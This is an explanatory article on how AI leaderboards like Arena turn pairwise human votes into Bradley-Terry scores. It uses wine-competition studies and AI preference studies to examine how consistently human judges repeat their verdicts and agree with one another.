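# Judge inconsistency and the reliability of AI model leaderboards built on pairwise votes

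## How pairwise votes become a ranking of models

On a pairwise-vote leaderboard, a person types a question, two unnamed AI models answer it, and the person picks the answer they prefer. A statistical fit then turns millions of these choices into one score per model, and the leaderboard ranks the models by score. The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.

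Studies of wine contests, figure skating and music competitions have examined how often judges contradict themselves, whether being judged late helps an entrant, and how much a famous name helps. Voters on a leaderboard may have the same weaknesses. How much harm these do depends on the arithmetic that turns votes into ranks, most of which is simple enough to follow by hand.

### Who runs Arena

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described its method when the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. The project became a company in 2025. According to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, three of the paper's co-authors lead the company: Anastasios Angelopoulos as chief executive, Wei-Lin Chiang as chief technology officer and Ion Stoica as chairman. By June 2026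 Arena counted more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users.

Arena's public ranking is free, and the company earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses and to laboratories whose models it ranks. That income had reached a yearly rate of $100 million by June 2026, though Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, notes that it varies with use and is not recurring. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Businesses consult such evaluations when they choose between competing models. Laboratories also put unreleased versions on Arena under code names and use the votes to help decide which version to release. A difference of a few places on the leaderboard can therefore matter to both buyers and sellers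 of models.

### One battle, from prompt to vote

When someone enters a prompt, Arena draws two models, sends the prompt to both and shows their answers without names. In the interface that Chiang and colleagues described, the voter can choose either answer, press "tie", or press "both are bad". A voter who can't decide can keep chatting with both models until one does better. After the vote, the site reveals the two names and draws new models for the next prompt. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* still described this procedure in November 2026. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. The site also excludes votes from a mode in which people pick the two models by name.

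The basic calculation uses only which two models met and whether the vote was a win, a loss or a tie. It leaves out the voter's reasons and the strength of the preference, so a vote from someone who found one answer slightly better counts as much as a vote from someone who found the other answer useless. The person who wrote the prompt normally judges the answers, and does so only once. Ordinary battles therefore contain almost no cases of one person judging the same two answers again, or of several people judging them.

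According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, publicly available models typically have equal chances of being selected for a comparison. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Since July 2026, a new model can appear sooner with a provisional score from Arena's AutoEval, which uses a reward model's votes in place of people's until enough human votes arrive. A reward model is an AI system trained on past votes to predict which answer people will prefer.

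In March 2026 Arena started turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* it has counted those votes since 12 May. Voters in these battles can skip but cannot declare a tie, so every counted vote is for one answer.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from votes to a ranking, Arena uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor i one number, its strength θi, and derives every win probability from the difference between two strengths:

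P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. If their strengths differ by 1, the stronger model has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Adding the same amount to every model's strength doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences.

Under this formula, the odds that i beats j are exp(θi − θj), so odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A beats B in 60% of battles, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C in 60%, the formula predicts odds of 2.25 to 1 for A against C, or about 69%, even if A and C have never met. Arena needs this inference because some pairs meet far more often than others. Among twelve prominent models in the early data of Chiang and colleagues, the number of battles per pair ranged from 30 to 3,053.

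Real votes seldom fit such a chain exactly. Suppose each pair among A, B and C has had 100 battles, and that A beat B 60 times, B beat C 60 times, and A beat C only 60 times, where the chain predicts 69. No set of three strengths reproduces all of these results. The fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the strengths that make the whole record of votes most probable. With those strengths, each model's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. Here A won 120 of its 200 battles, and the fit gives it a 56.7% chance against B and a 63.3% chance against C, which add up to 120 expected wins. A's estimated chance against B is lower than the 60% of battles it won against B because A beat C less often than the chain predicts. On a real leaderboard, a model's score can also change because of battles between other models.

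Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all votes at once gives the same strengths whatever order the votes came in. Elo ratings, the chess system that Arena used at first, normally change after each game, so the same games in another order can produce different ratings. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because its strengths are better statistical estimates.

The formula handles only wins and losses, so ties need a convention. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Arena's convention, which counts a decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model and a tie as one win for each model. A tie is therefore half a win and half a loss. Other statistical models give ties their own probability. Arena also weights the votes to offset the uneven choice of pairs, so that a pair doesn't gain influence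 just because it is compared often, and it publishes additional scores that adjust for the style of answers.

All of this assumes that one number per competitor is enough, which may not be true. A could beat B, B beat C, and C beat A if each had an ability that the next one lacked. Maximum likelihood still gives a definite set of strengths that best fits the observed results overall, but the predicted win rate for a particular pair can be wrong.

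### From strengths to scores

Arena stretches the strengths onto a scale where a score gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of θ in the formula above is then 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. Huang and colleagues write the conversion as 400 times the strength plus a constant, which is the same thing if the strengths are in powers of ten. The constant is arbitrary. In the version they studied, Arena fixed one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and placed all the others relative to it. A score of 1,500 therefore means nothing by itself. What has a meaning is the gap D between two scores:

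P(higher-scoring model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Score gap | Expected win rate of the higher-scoring model | Wins per 1,000 battles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 507 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 514 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 571 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 640 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 760 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 909 |

These rates count a tie as half a win. A model with a 10-point lead could win 36.4% of its battles, lose 33.6% and tie 30%. Most users would not notice such a lead. Even when the gap is 100 points, which looks large on a leaderboard, the lower model has a win rate above one in three.

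### What a confidence interval on a score covers

Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range that Arena builds so that 95% of such ranges contain the true score. "True score" here means only the score the model would get from an unlimited number of votes by the same kinds of voters on the same kinds of prompts. The interval allows for chance variation in the votes people cast.

If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is, their strengths are precisely known, and only decisive votes count, then each vote is close to a coin toss. After n votes, the standard error of the model's estimated strength θ is about 2/√n, or 347/√n in points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is roughly 22 points after 1,000 votes, 7 after 10,000 and 2 after 100,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes.

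In a worked example on votes released in July 2025, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the leaderboard, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1,124, with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. An earlier preview of the same model is second at 1,098, with an interval from 1,082 to 1,114. The two intervals don't overlap. The fourth and fifth models are about one point apart, and their intervals extend nearly seven points either way, so their order could easily be due to chance. Next to each rank, Arena now publishes the range of ranks that the intervals allow.

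Chiang and colleagues tested their confidence intervals on votes simulated with the Bradley-Terry formula from a set of made-up true strengths. The intervals contained the true strengths about as often as they should, which is good evidence that the statistics work as intended. But the simulation did not include voters who depart from the formula, such as those who favour one side of the screen or get tired.

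Voters can be biased, and a score's confidence interval does not account for that. When Arena began turning ordinary chats into battles, it found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and it had to add a correction. More votes would not have removed this bias, and if a bias favours one model, they narrow the interval around the wrong score.

The gap between two models' scores also depends partly on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the open model Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations, which correspond to gaps of roughly 590 and 23 points on the leaderboard's scale. Thirty prompts is a small sample, but the difference between these topics is too large for noise to plausibly explain.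 The voters are also not a cross-section of the public. Chiang and colleagues expected mostly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations they collected were in English. If the voters or their questions change, a model's score can move outside its old interval even if the model stays the same.

The standard calculation also treats votes as independent, but one person's votes all reflect the same tastes. Two hundred votes from one person therefore carry less information about the public than one vote each from two hundred people.

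### Retest reliability, consensus and validity

Calling human judgments "reliable" can mean several things, and much of the confusion about leaderboards comes from mixing them up. Retest reliability is how often the same person gives the same verdict when judging the same thing again. Consensus is how often different people give the same verdict on the same thing. Validity is how well a verdict measures the quality it is meant to measure.

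Voters can each be perfectly consistent over time and still disagree with one another. Suppose Ana likes short answers, Ben likes long ones, and Chioma cares only about whether the facts are right. They compare a short answer and a long answer, both correct. Ana votes for the short one, Ben votes for the long one, and Chioma declares a tie. If each gives the same verdict every time they are asked, their retest reliability is perfect. But no two of them agree, and the vote splits 50:50, so the score gap is zero.

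If three people who toss a coin before every vote replaced them, the split over many battles would again be 50:50 and the score gap zero. Win rate alone can't distinguish the two groups, but they need different remedies. More careful voting would help with the coin-tossers, who have no preference to record, but not with Ana and Ben, who already know what they want. Their ranking depends on who votes, so if ten more people like Ana joined the site, the model with short answers would take the lead.

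Votes can lack validity even when voters agree with each other and don't change their minds. All three voters might prefer the same confident answer, this week and next, even though it contains a wrong date. Their votes would be a valid measure of preference but not of accuracy. Arena set out to measure preference, so a buyer who reads the top place as "most capable" is using the votes to measure something else.

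Chiang and colleagues compared crowd votes with expert judgments on 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models. The experts were graduate students who did not know which model had written which answer and spent three to five minutes checking each battle with search engines. The original voters agreed with an expert in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases, depending on the expert and the pair of models. The two experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of cases for one pair of models and 79.4% for the other. For that second pair, one expert agreed more often with the crowd than with the other expert.

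These figures measure consensus but not retest reliability, because they compare the votes of different people. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer, as with Ana and Ben. The additional disagreement between voters and experts came mostly from voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, which makes the ranking less valid as a measure of accuracy. In July 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard that ranks models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by votes.

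## How consistently expert judges score the same thing twice

To measure retest reliability, people must judge the same thing twice without noticing, because if they recognise it, they can repeat their first verdict from memory. This is easy to arrange in wine contests, where one glass of red looks much like another. An organiser can pour several glasses from one bottle and give them different numbers within a flight, the series of wines that a judge tastes in one go. These blind duplicates contain the same wine, so any difference in a judge's scores for them comes from the judge or the tasting conditions.

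### Three glasses from one bottle

Robert Hodgson, a winery owner and retired professor who had taught statistics, wanted to know why his wines won at some contests and got nothing at others. He and the organisers of the California State Fair wine competition tested the fair's judges every year from 2005 to 2008, with 65 to 70 judges taking part each year. Each panel of four expert judges received a flight of 30 wines that included triplicates, three glasses from the same bottle (Hodgson, 2008, *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*).

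About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold. The Phoenix New Times reports that scores typically varied by four points either way, so a judge could score the same bottle anywhere from 82 to 90. Only about 10% of judges stayed within two points either way.

To know how bad the first figure is, we need to know how often judges would repeat an award by luck. A judge who hands out awards at random, giving 40% of glasses nothing, 30% a bronze, 20% a silver and 10% a gold, would give all three glasses in a triplicate the same award 10% of the time (0.4³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³). A judge with several triplicates would rarely repeat the award in all of them by luck, so this calculation doesn't show that the State Fair's judges were guessing. But the share of repeats alone can't separate a fairly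 consistent judge from a lucky one. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, Hodgson and Cao (2013) calculated how often a judge would pass a test of consistency by chance, for stricter and looser definitions of a "similar" award. When they applied the test to results from a major competition, few judges passed, and many who failed had long careers in the wine industry.

In the State Fair study, judges repeated their dislikes more consistently than their likes, perhaps because faults are easier to recognise than excellence. The scoring bands may also contribute. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) describes an international scale on which bronze starts at 80 points, silver at 85 and gold at 90. On such a scale, a wine the judge dislikes can go from 65 to 78 and still get no award, while a wine the judge likes can change medal by moving one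 point.

Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance on every panel, which splits the variation in a panel's scores into differences between wines, differences between judges and a remainder. The awards depended solely on the quality of the wine in only about half of the panels. In the other half, they probably also depended on who was judging.

### Why measures of consistency disagree

A judge can look very consistent by one measure and very inconsistent by another. The three invented judges below each score the same five wines twice, with medal cutoffs at 80, 85 and 90 points.

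| Judge | First scores | Second scores | Correlation | Exact repeats | Average change | Same medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84, 86, 88, 90, 92 | 88, 90, 92, 94, 96 | 1.00 | 0 of 5 | 4 points | 2 of 5 |
| B | 86, 87, 88, 87, 86 | 87, 86, 87, 88, 87 | 0.00 | 0 of 5 | 1 point | 5 of 5 |
| C | 86, 86, 86, 86, 92 | 86, 86, 86, 92, 86 | −0.25 | 3 of 5 | 2.4 points | 3 of 5 |

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the wines that did well the first time also do well the second time. It ignores any shift that affects all wines equally, so Judge A gets a 1 despite scoring every wine four points higher the second time. Judge B's scores never change by more than a point, and every wine gets a silver both times, but B's small preferences among the wines don't carry over at all. Judge C repeats three scores exactly but has a negative correlation because C's only gold went to a different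 wine each time.

For pairwise votes, correlation is the more useful guide. If Judge A had to choose the better wine from each of the ten possible pairs, A would make the same choices both times. Judge B has a favourite both times in six of the pairs, but the favourite changes in three of those six, which is as often as if B had chosen at random. Yet B is the most consistent of the three judges when measured by medals.

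Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when a judge uses one category for most items. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of repeats that agree and c is the share that would agree by chance. A judge who gives silver to 90% of wines and gold to the rest would agree with themselves 82% of the time by chance. If they agree 85% of the time, kappa is only 0.17. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses, such as a silver followed by a gold. In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) suggested a weighted kappa of 0.7 as the minimum for an expert. Fewer than 30% of the judges would have met that minimum in his State Fair study, and the same was true in a large Australian study.

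Variance components explain why even the correlation is not a fixed property of a judge. Suppose that each score is the judge's stable opinion of the wine plus random noise. Then the expected correlation between two sets of scores is

r = V(opinion) / (V(opinion) + V(noise))

where V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Take a judge whose noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the judge's opinions of the wines in a flight have a standard deviation of 4 points, r is 0.8. If the wines are closer in quality and the figure is 2 points, r falls to 0.5, and at 1 point it is 0.2. The judge is no more careless in the last flight than in the first, but the wines are harder to tell apart.

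### Repeats in other tastings and other professions

The two measures also give different results on real scores from the Australian study. Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, collected scores over 15 years from 571 people taking an advanced tasting course, three quarters of them winemakers. The tasters knew that the course was testing them but not which wines were duplicates. By correlation, two thirds of them were significantly reliable on red wines and only half on whites. By the gap between the two scores, most were consistent. Most of them also spread their scores widely enough to tell the wines apart, unlike Judge B, who gives every wine nearly the same score.

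Gawell and Godden suspected that the tasters scored reds more consistently because they could see the depth of colour, which tends to go with flavour. A visible cue can make a judge more consistent without making them a better taster. Similarly, someone who always voted for the longer of two answers would have perfect retest reliability.

In 2012 Robert Ashton reviewed published studies in which experienced tasters scored the same wines more than once, and found that the correlation between a judge's repeated scores averaged about 0.5. The Wine Gourd (2018), a blog that analyses wine data, breaks down five of Ashton's six studies by group of tasters. It reports the percentage of variation that was reproducible, which is the square of the correlation. The group averages range from 8% to 55%, or correlations of roughly 0.28 to 0.74. Two of Hodgson's State Fair panels are among the lowest, at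 12% and 8%.

The blog concludes from these figures that less than half of the variation in wine scores is reproducible, but that estimate is too low. The squared correlation measures how well the first score predicts the second, and both contain noise. As in the formula above, r itself is the share of a single score's variation that comes from the judge's stable opinion, so at Ashton's average about half of the variation is stable.

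Squaring a correlation also hides its sign. In the State Fair panel with an average of 8%, the least consistent judge's figure is 14%, which is possible only if that judge's correlation was negative, at about −0.37. The best judge on that panel had 80%, a correlation of about 0.89. But a flight of 30 wines has room for only a few triplicates, so luck alone would give four equally good judges quite different figures.

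Ashton compared wine with six other fields in which professionals make repeated judgments: meteorology, business, auditing, personnel management, medicine and clinical psychology. Across 41 studies, the averages for these fields ranged from 49% to 83% on the blog's scale, or correlations of 0.70 to 0.91. The best groups of wine tasters overlap with the bottom of that range, but most fall well below it. Some of the difference may arise because auditors or doctors see cases that differ more from one another than the wines in a flight do, which would give them a higher correlation for the same amount of noise. The gap is large enough that tasters are probably noisier as well, but these figures alone aren't enough to determine by how much.

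If a judge's score for the same wine varies from glass to glass, its medal depends partly on chance. Bodington (2017), in *Disentangling Wine Judges’ Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference*, used blind duplicates to treat each rating as one random draw from the range of ratings a judge might have given. He showed that awards based on the average of that range would have gone to different wines. If a judge would give a certain wine bronze 20% of the time, silver 50% and gold 30%, two glasses of it would get the same medal only 38% of the time.

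Averaging several scores reduces this noise. With a correlation of 0.45 between repeats, roughly the average for Gawell and Godden's reds, the mean of three scores would have a reliability of about 0.71 if all three judges had the same taste. If their tastes had nothing in common, the reliability would stay at 0.45, because averaging would reduce the variation from their stable opinions as much as the noise. Gawell and Godden found that combining three tasters' scores made the results more consistent for reds, but the trend for whites was less clear.

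Bodington found that the correlations between pairs of judges' scores at the 2019 State Fair were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. Independent noise in each judge's scores lowers these correlations, so values this high mean that these judges must have been more repeatable than Hodgson's two weak panels. The fair's forms, which listed each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and sugar for every judge, may have increased this agreement, because judges who react alike to that information will agree regardless of how the wine tastes.

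### The same wine in another contest

In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) also followed more than 4,000 wines through contests held in 2003. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three contests, 47% won gold in at least one, and 84% of those winners got no award in at least one other. Winning gold at one contest was statistically unrelated to winning gold at another.

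Pure chance can produce similar figures. If every contest gave gold to a random 15% of its entries, 48% of the wines that entered four contests would win at least one gold, and about 11% would win two or more. If each contest also left a random 43% of entries without any award, about 84% of the gold winners would receive no award in at least one of their other contests. A winery that enters enough contests can expect a gold without making a better wine. Goode (2009), in *Are wine competitions reliable?*, called the conclusions "extremely discouraging" and asked whether the problem was peculiar to the United States.

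Organisers objected, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*, the chairman of the Los Angeles County Fair's contest dismissed the idea that everything is chance as "hogwash". Joe Roberts, a wine educator, argued more convincingly that contests differ in how well they are run and how skilled their judges are, so a meaningful gold from a good contest can look random when pooled with golds from all the others. This could be true of one good contest among many bad ones, but if several of the 13 contests had measured the same quality well, their golds should have tended to go to the same wines.

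Contests also differ in their rules. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, compared five of the largest international contests and found that a wine with 90 points gets a gold at three of them and a silver at the other two. Two of the five give medals to about 30% of entries, and the other three give them to between 71% and 83%. Different standards alone wouldn't make golds from different contests independent, because if contests ranked wines in the same order, every wine with a gold from a strict contest would also get one from any lenient contest it entered.

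The comparison is limited as a retest because the judges change along with the contest. Each panel could be perfectly consistent and still have its own taste, just as some voters prefer short answers and others prefer long ones. Hodgson also noted that wineries might be sending different samples to different contests. His 13-contest study is good evidence that a gold medal is a poor predictor of what the next panel will think, but only the triplicates show that individual judges contradict themselves.

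### Which tasting conditions also apply to reading

Some of the inconsistency may come from the conditions of wine judging more than from the judges. A State Fair judge who often gets flights of thirty or more wines called that "a tall order for a single person" in *wine competitions are they a hoax*. Bodington lists palate fatigue, the carry-over of one wine's taste into the next, temperature and exposure to air among the factors that can make the scores of blind duplicates differ. Fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because The Wine Gourd found similarly low reproducibility whether tasters repeated a wine on the same day, in the same week or in the same year.

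A person comparing two texts mostly avoids these problems. The words don't change between readings, and the voter can reread the first answer after finishing the second. People get tired of reading too, but an Arena voter can stop after one battle, while a contest judge has to finish the flight.

Contest judges must also keep their scale steady from the first glass to the thirtieth. If they become stricter after lunch, all the afternoon's wines get lower scores. Pairwise votes avoid this problem because the judge is equally strict with both answers in a battle, so a general shift in strictness cancels out, as it did for Judge A.

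Producers tend to enter wines they think are good, and the narrow range of quality lowers the correlation between a judge's repeat scores even when the judge is no noisier than usual. Voters face the same difficulty with the models at the top of a leaderboard, which are also close together. Buyers care most about the order of these models.

Medal thresholds exaggerate small changes in score. As De Nicolò and Dubois point out, a wine on 89 points can miss a medal that starts at 90 even if the two scores don't differ significantly. If a judge with a noise of 2 points tastes three glasses of a wine whose average score from that judge is in the middle of a five-point silver band, all three would get silver only about half the time. If the average is on the border between silver and gold, all three would get the same medal about a quarter of the time. So Hodgson's finding that only a tenth of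 judges stayed within one medal group sounds worse than it is. But the thresholds don't explain the judges who went from bronze to gold, which takes a change of at least 6 points on this scale. A vote is even coarser than a medal because it usually records only which answer won, so a tiny change of opinion can reverse it when two answers are nearly equal.

The last objection is that a few bad judges distort the average. Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, told the Los Angeles Times that contest judges lack the training to give repeatable evaluations. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) compared the ratings of 54 judges across 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly with other judges' ratings, but about 10% of judges gave ratings indistinguishable from random ones. This tests consensus, so a perfectly consistent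 judge with unusual tastes could fail it too. Blind duplicates would distinguish that judge from a random one, but ordinary battles don't include them. A leaderboard also doesn't train its voters, so it has less protection against weak judges than a wine contest does, except that it averages the votes of far more people.

### From repeated scores to repeated choices

The correlation r between a wine judge's first and second scores for the same wines can be converted into the chance that the judge would repeat a vote. Suppose a judge picks the better of two wines drawn at random from a flight, and later chooses between them again without recognising them. If the judge's opinions and noise are both normally distributed, the chance of picking the same wine both times is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

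| Judgments | Correlation between repeats | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|
| Two of Hodgson's State Fair panels | 0.28 to 0.35 | 59% to 61% |
| Wine tasters on average, in Ashton's review | 0.5 | 67% |
| Averages for the six other fields | 0.70 to 0.91 | 75% to 86% |

If a judge's first and second scores for the same items have a correlation of 0.5, the flip rate would be 25%. The flip rate is the chance that a single choice is the opposite of the judge's stable preference. People voting on model answers may well be more consistent, since they avoid the fatigue and shifting scoring scale that affect expert judges, but the only way to find out is to have them vote on the same pairs again.

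These percentages average easy and hard pairs together, and judges reverse themselves much more often on the hard ones. If two wines are so close that a judge picks the one they really prefer only 60% of the time, the judge will make the same choice twice in just 52% of cases.

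## How consistently people vote on the same pair of answers

Researchers have occasionally asked people to judge the same two AI answers again, days or weeks later. In one study the second verdict matched the first 68% of the time, and in another 94%. The judges and the answers differed greatly between the two studies, so neither figure describes voters in general.

### The same person judging twice

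The 68% comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Its 87 participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT. For each question, the same model wrote two answers, one with access to notes about the participant's life and preferences and one without. The participant saw both side by side and compared them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Apart from the scale, this is much like an ordinary battle, because untrained people judged answers to their own questions.

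Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%), whereas random choices would match half the time. They repeated 34 of 46 initially strong preferences (73.9%) but only 17 of 29 slight ones (58.6%). The researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable and tested their models only on the strong ones.

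If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure would be 57% to 77%. But they came from only ten people, some of whom are probably more consistent than others. Even a correlation of 0.1 among each person's results would widen the interval to about 54% to 80%. The interval is 41% to 74% for slight preferences and 60% to 84% for strong ones. These intervals overlap enough that the difference could be due to chance, although it would be surprising if people were just as consistent when their preferences were slight.

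People probably changed sides less often than the 68% consistency rate implies. All 75 first verdicts favoured one of the answers, so anyone who chose "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent. In the main data, 18% of verdicts were "about the same". If the second round had the same share, 13 or 14 of the 24 mismatches would be ties and about ten would be reversals.

Other parts of the design may have made people look more consistent than they are. People can remember a striking answer for three days, and the researchers had selected pairs in which the notes made a substantial difference. People who return for a second session may also be more conscientious than those who don't.

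The 94% comes from SciArena, a leaderboard on which researchers vote on AI answers to questions about scientific literature. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from each of four groups of disciplines and had the original voters judge the answers again at least two weeks later. The share of verdicts that stayed the same ranged from 91% in healthcare to 96% in the humanities and social sciences. With 400 comparisons, the confidence interval around the average runs from about 91% to 96%. This doesn't account for several verdicts coming from the same person.

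These voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had taken an hour of training. They could judge an answer by whether its citations supported its claims, and could apply the same test two weeks later. Each pair also came from two different models in a large pool, so one answer was often plainly better, whereas in the memory study the same model wrote both. Trained experts reached 94% under these conditions, and Arena's voters are probably less consistent. The memory study is the closer comparison for battles between two models of nearly equal strength.

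In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters followed written rules to choose between two sets of cause-and-effect links drawn from a text. They agreed with their own earlier choices 90.5% of the time. The study's other percentages fit a panel of seven people, so the 90.5% could be based on as few as 21 repeated comparisons. The result suggests that clear rules help people make the same choice again, but Arena's voters get no such rules.

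Repeated ratings also occur by accident. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100, for cases where someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One person had given the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another had given a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54.

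The team examined only the 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, so we can't use them to estimate how often people vote inconsistently, but they do suggest why it happens. In 25 of them, the team concluded that the content gave people no basis for a stable preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, people had reasons to prefer either answer. For example, a neutral answer about Kanye West can seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

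### Different people judging the same pair

Agreement between people is easier to measure than retest reliability because nobody has to judge the same pair twice. It is also usually lower. When Zhao and colleagues gave their 400 examples to a second expert from a closely related field, the two experts agreed on 82% of them.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared long research reports written by AI and were encouraged to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used shorter tasks, such as summarising or rewriting a text, and accepted only raters who had passed a test on easy pairs. In *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), people compared two AI-made slides that copied the same scientific figure. In *AttuneBench*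 (2026), three raters chose between answers meant to give emotional support.

| What people compared | Judges per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about scientific literature | 2 | 82% |
| Research reports | 3 | 71.4% |
| Answers to everyday instructions | 4 | 67.0% |
| Copies of scientific figures | 2 or more | 59.1% |
| Emotional-support answers | 3 | 49.1% to 62.6% |

The figure for everyday instructions measures how often each person agreed with the majority of the other three, while the rest measure agreement between two people. The figure for copied slides is based on only 154 pairs, so its interval is wide, from about 51% to 67%.

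People agree more when answers can be checked. Lyu and colleagues found 74.3% agreement on reasoning about numbers and 59.5% on open questions. The research reports show the same pattern, with more agreement on law and technology than on the arts and daily life. The two *AttuneBench* raters who agreed least, at 49.1%, also differed most in age, sex and experience of anxiety, but there were only three raters, so this could be a coincidence.

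Agreement also depends on which pairs people judge. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept the best two for each question, so their experts compared reports of similar quality. Chiang and colleagues' early check of Arena's votes used easier pairs, because it compared GPT-4-Turbo, the site's top model at the time, with clearly weaker models. Voters and experts agreed in 73% to 83% of those battles.

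*DMoERM* (2024) reports that agreement in preference studies from 2019 to 2023 was usually 60% to 75%. Models have improved a lot since then, but most of the newer agreement figures are in or near the same range. That makes sense if the two answers in a pair tend to improve together.

### What ties and chance do to an agreement figure

Two studies of equally consistent people can report very different agreement rates because they treat ties differently. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed on about 63% of verdicts when ties were counted and 81% when they were excluded. Both figures can come from the same votes. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs of answers. They choose the same answer on 57 pairs, choose different answers on 13, and both declare a tie on 6. On the other 24, only one of them declares a tie. They agree on 63 of the 100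 pairs. Without the pairs where either declared a tie, they agree on 57 of 70, or about 81%.

Without a tie button, the study could give a third result. If people chose at random whenever they would have called a tie, these two would agree on about half of the 30 pairs where at least one of them wanted a tie, bringing their total agreement to 72%.

Cohen's kappa can correct the agreement between two people for chance, as it did for wine judges' consistency. The table assumes that the two people declare ties at the same rate and that neither favours one side.

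| Treatment of ties | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third verdict | 63% | 37% | 0.41 |
| Pairs with any tie are left out | 81% | 50% | 0.63 |
| No tie button | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |

People look most consistent when ties are left out, because this removes the pairs they found hardest. Agreement is lowest when ties count as a verdict. But people are less likely to agree by chance with three options than with two, so much of the difference from a forced choice disappears in kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

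Lv and colleagues did not allow ties, which in their pilot studies had clustered on borderline pairs and become the noisiest part of the data. They report a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, of 0.428 (confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444). In a forced choice between two reports in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so this kappa corresponds to 71.4% agreement, which is 42.8% of the way from 50% to 100%.

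Fan and colleagues don't state whether the 59.1% agreement on the copied slides includes ties, which people declared in 30% of all comparisons. If a tie counts as a third verdict, chance agreement is about 34% and kappa is 0.38. If the figure excludes ties, kappa is only 0.18.

When one verdict is very common, kappa can be very low even if people usually agree. In *ragR* (2026), two people checked whether 30 statements had support in a text. One marked all 30 as supported, and the other disagreed on a single statement. They agreed on 97% of the statements, but kappa was 0, meaning their agreement was no better than chance. *PairPref* (2026) points out that agreement on the common verdict doesn't establish that people agree about the exceptions.

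On a leaderboard, the most common verdict is a win for the stronger model. In the battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 13B that Chiang and colleagues had experts check, one expert gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 89.4% and the other 86.9%. Two people voting at random with those win rates would agree 79% of the time. The experts agreed 89.8% of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.5. If the votes are instead recorded as "left answer" or "right answer", with sides assigned at random, chance agreement is 50% and the same votes give a kappa of 0.8.

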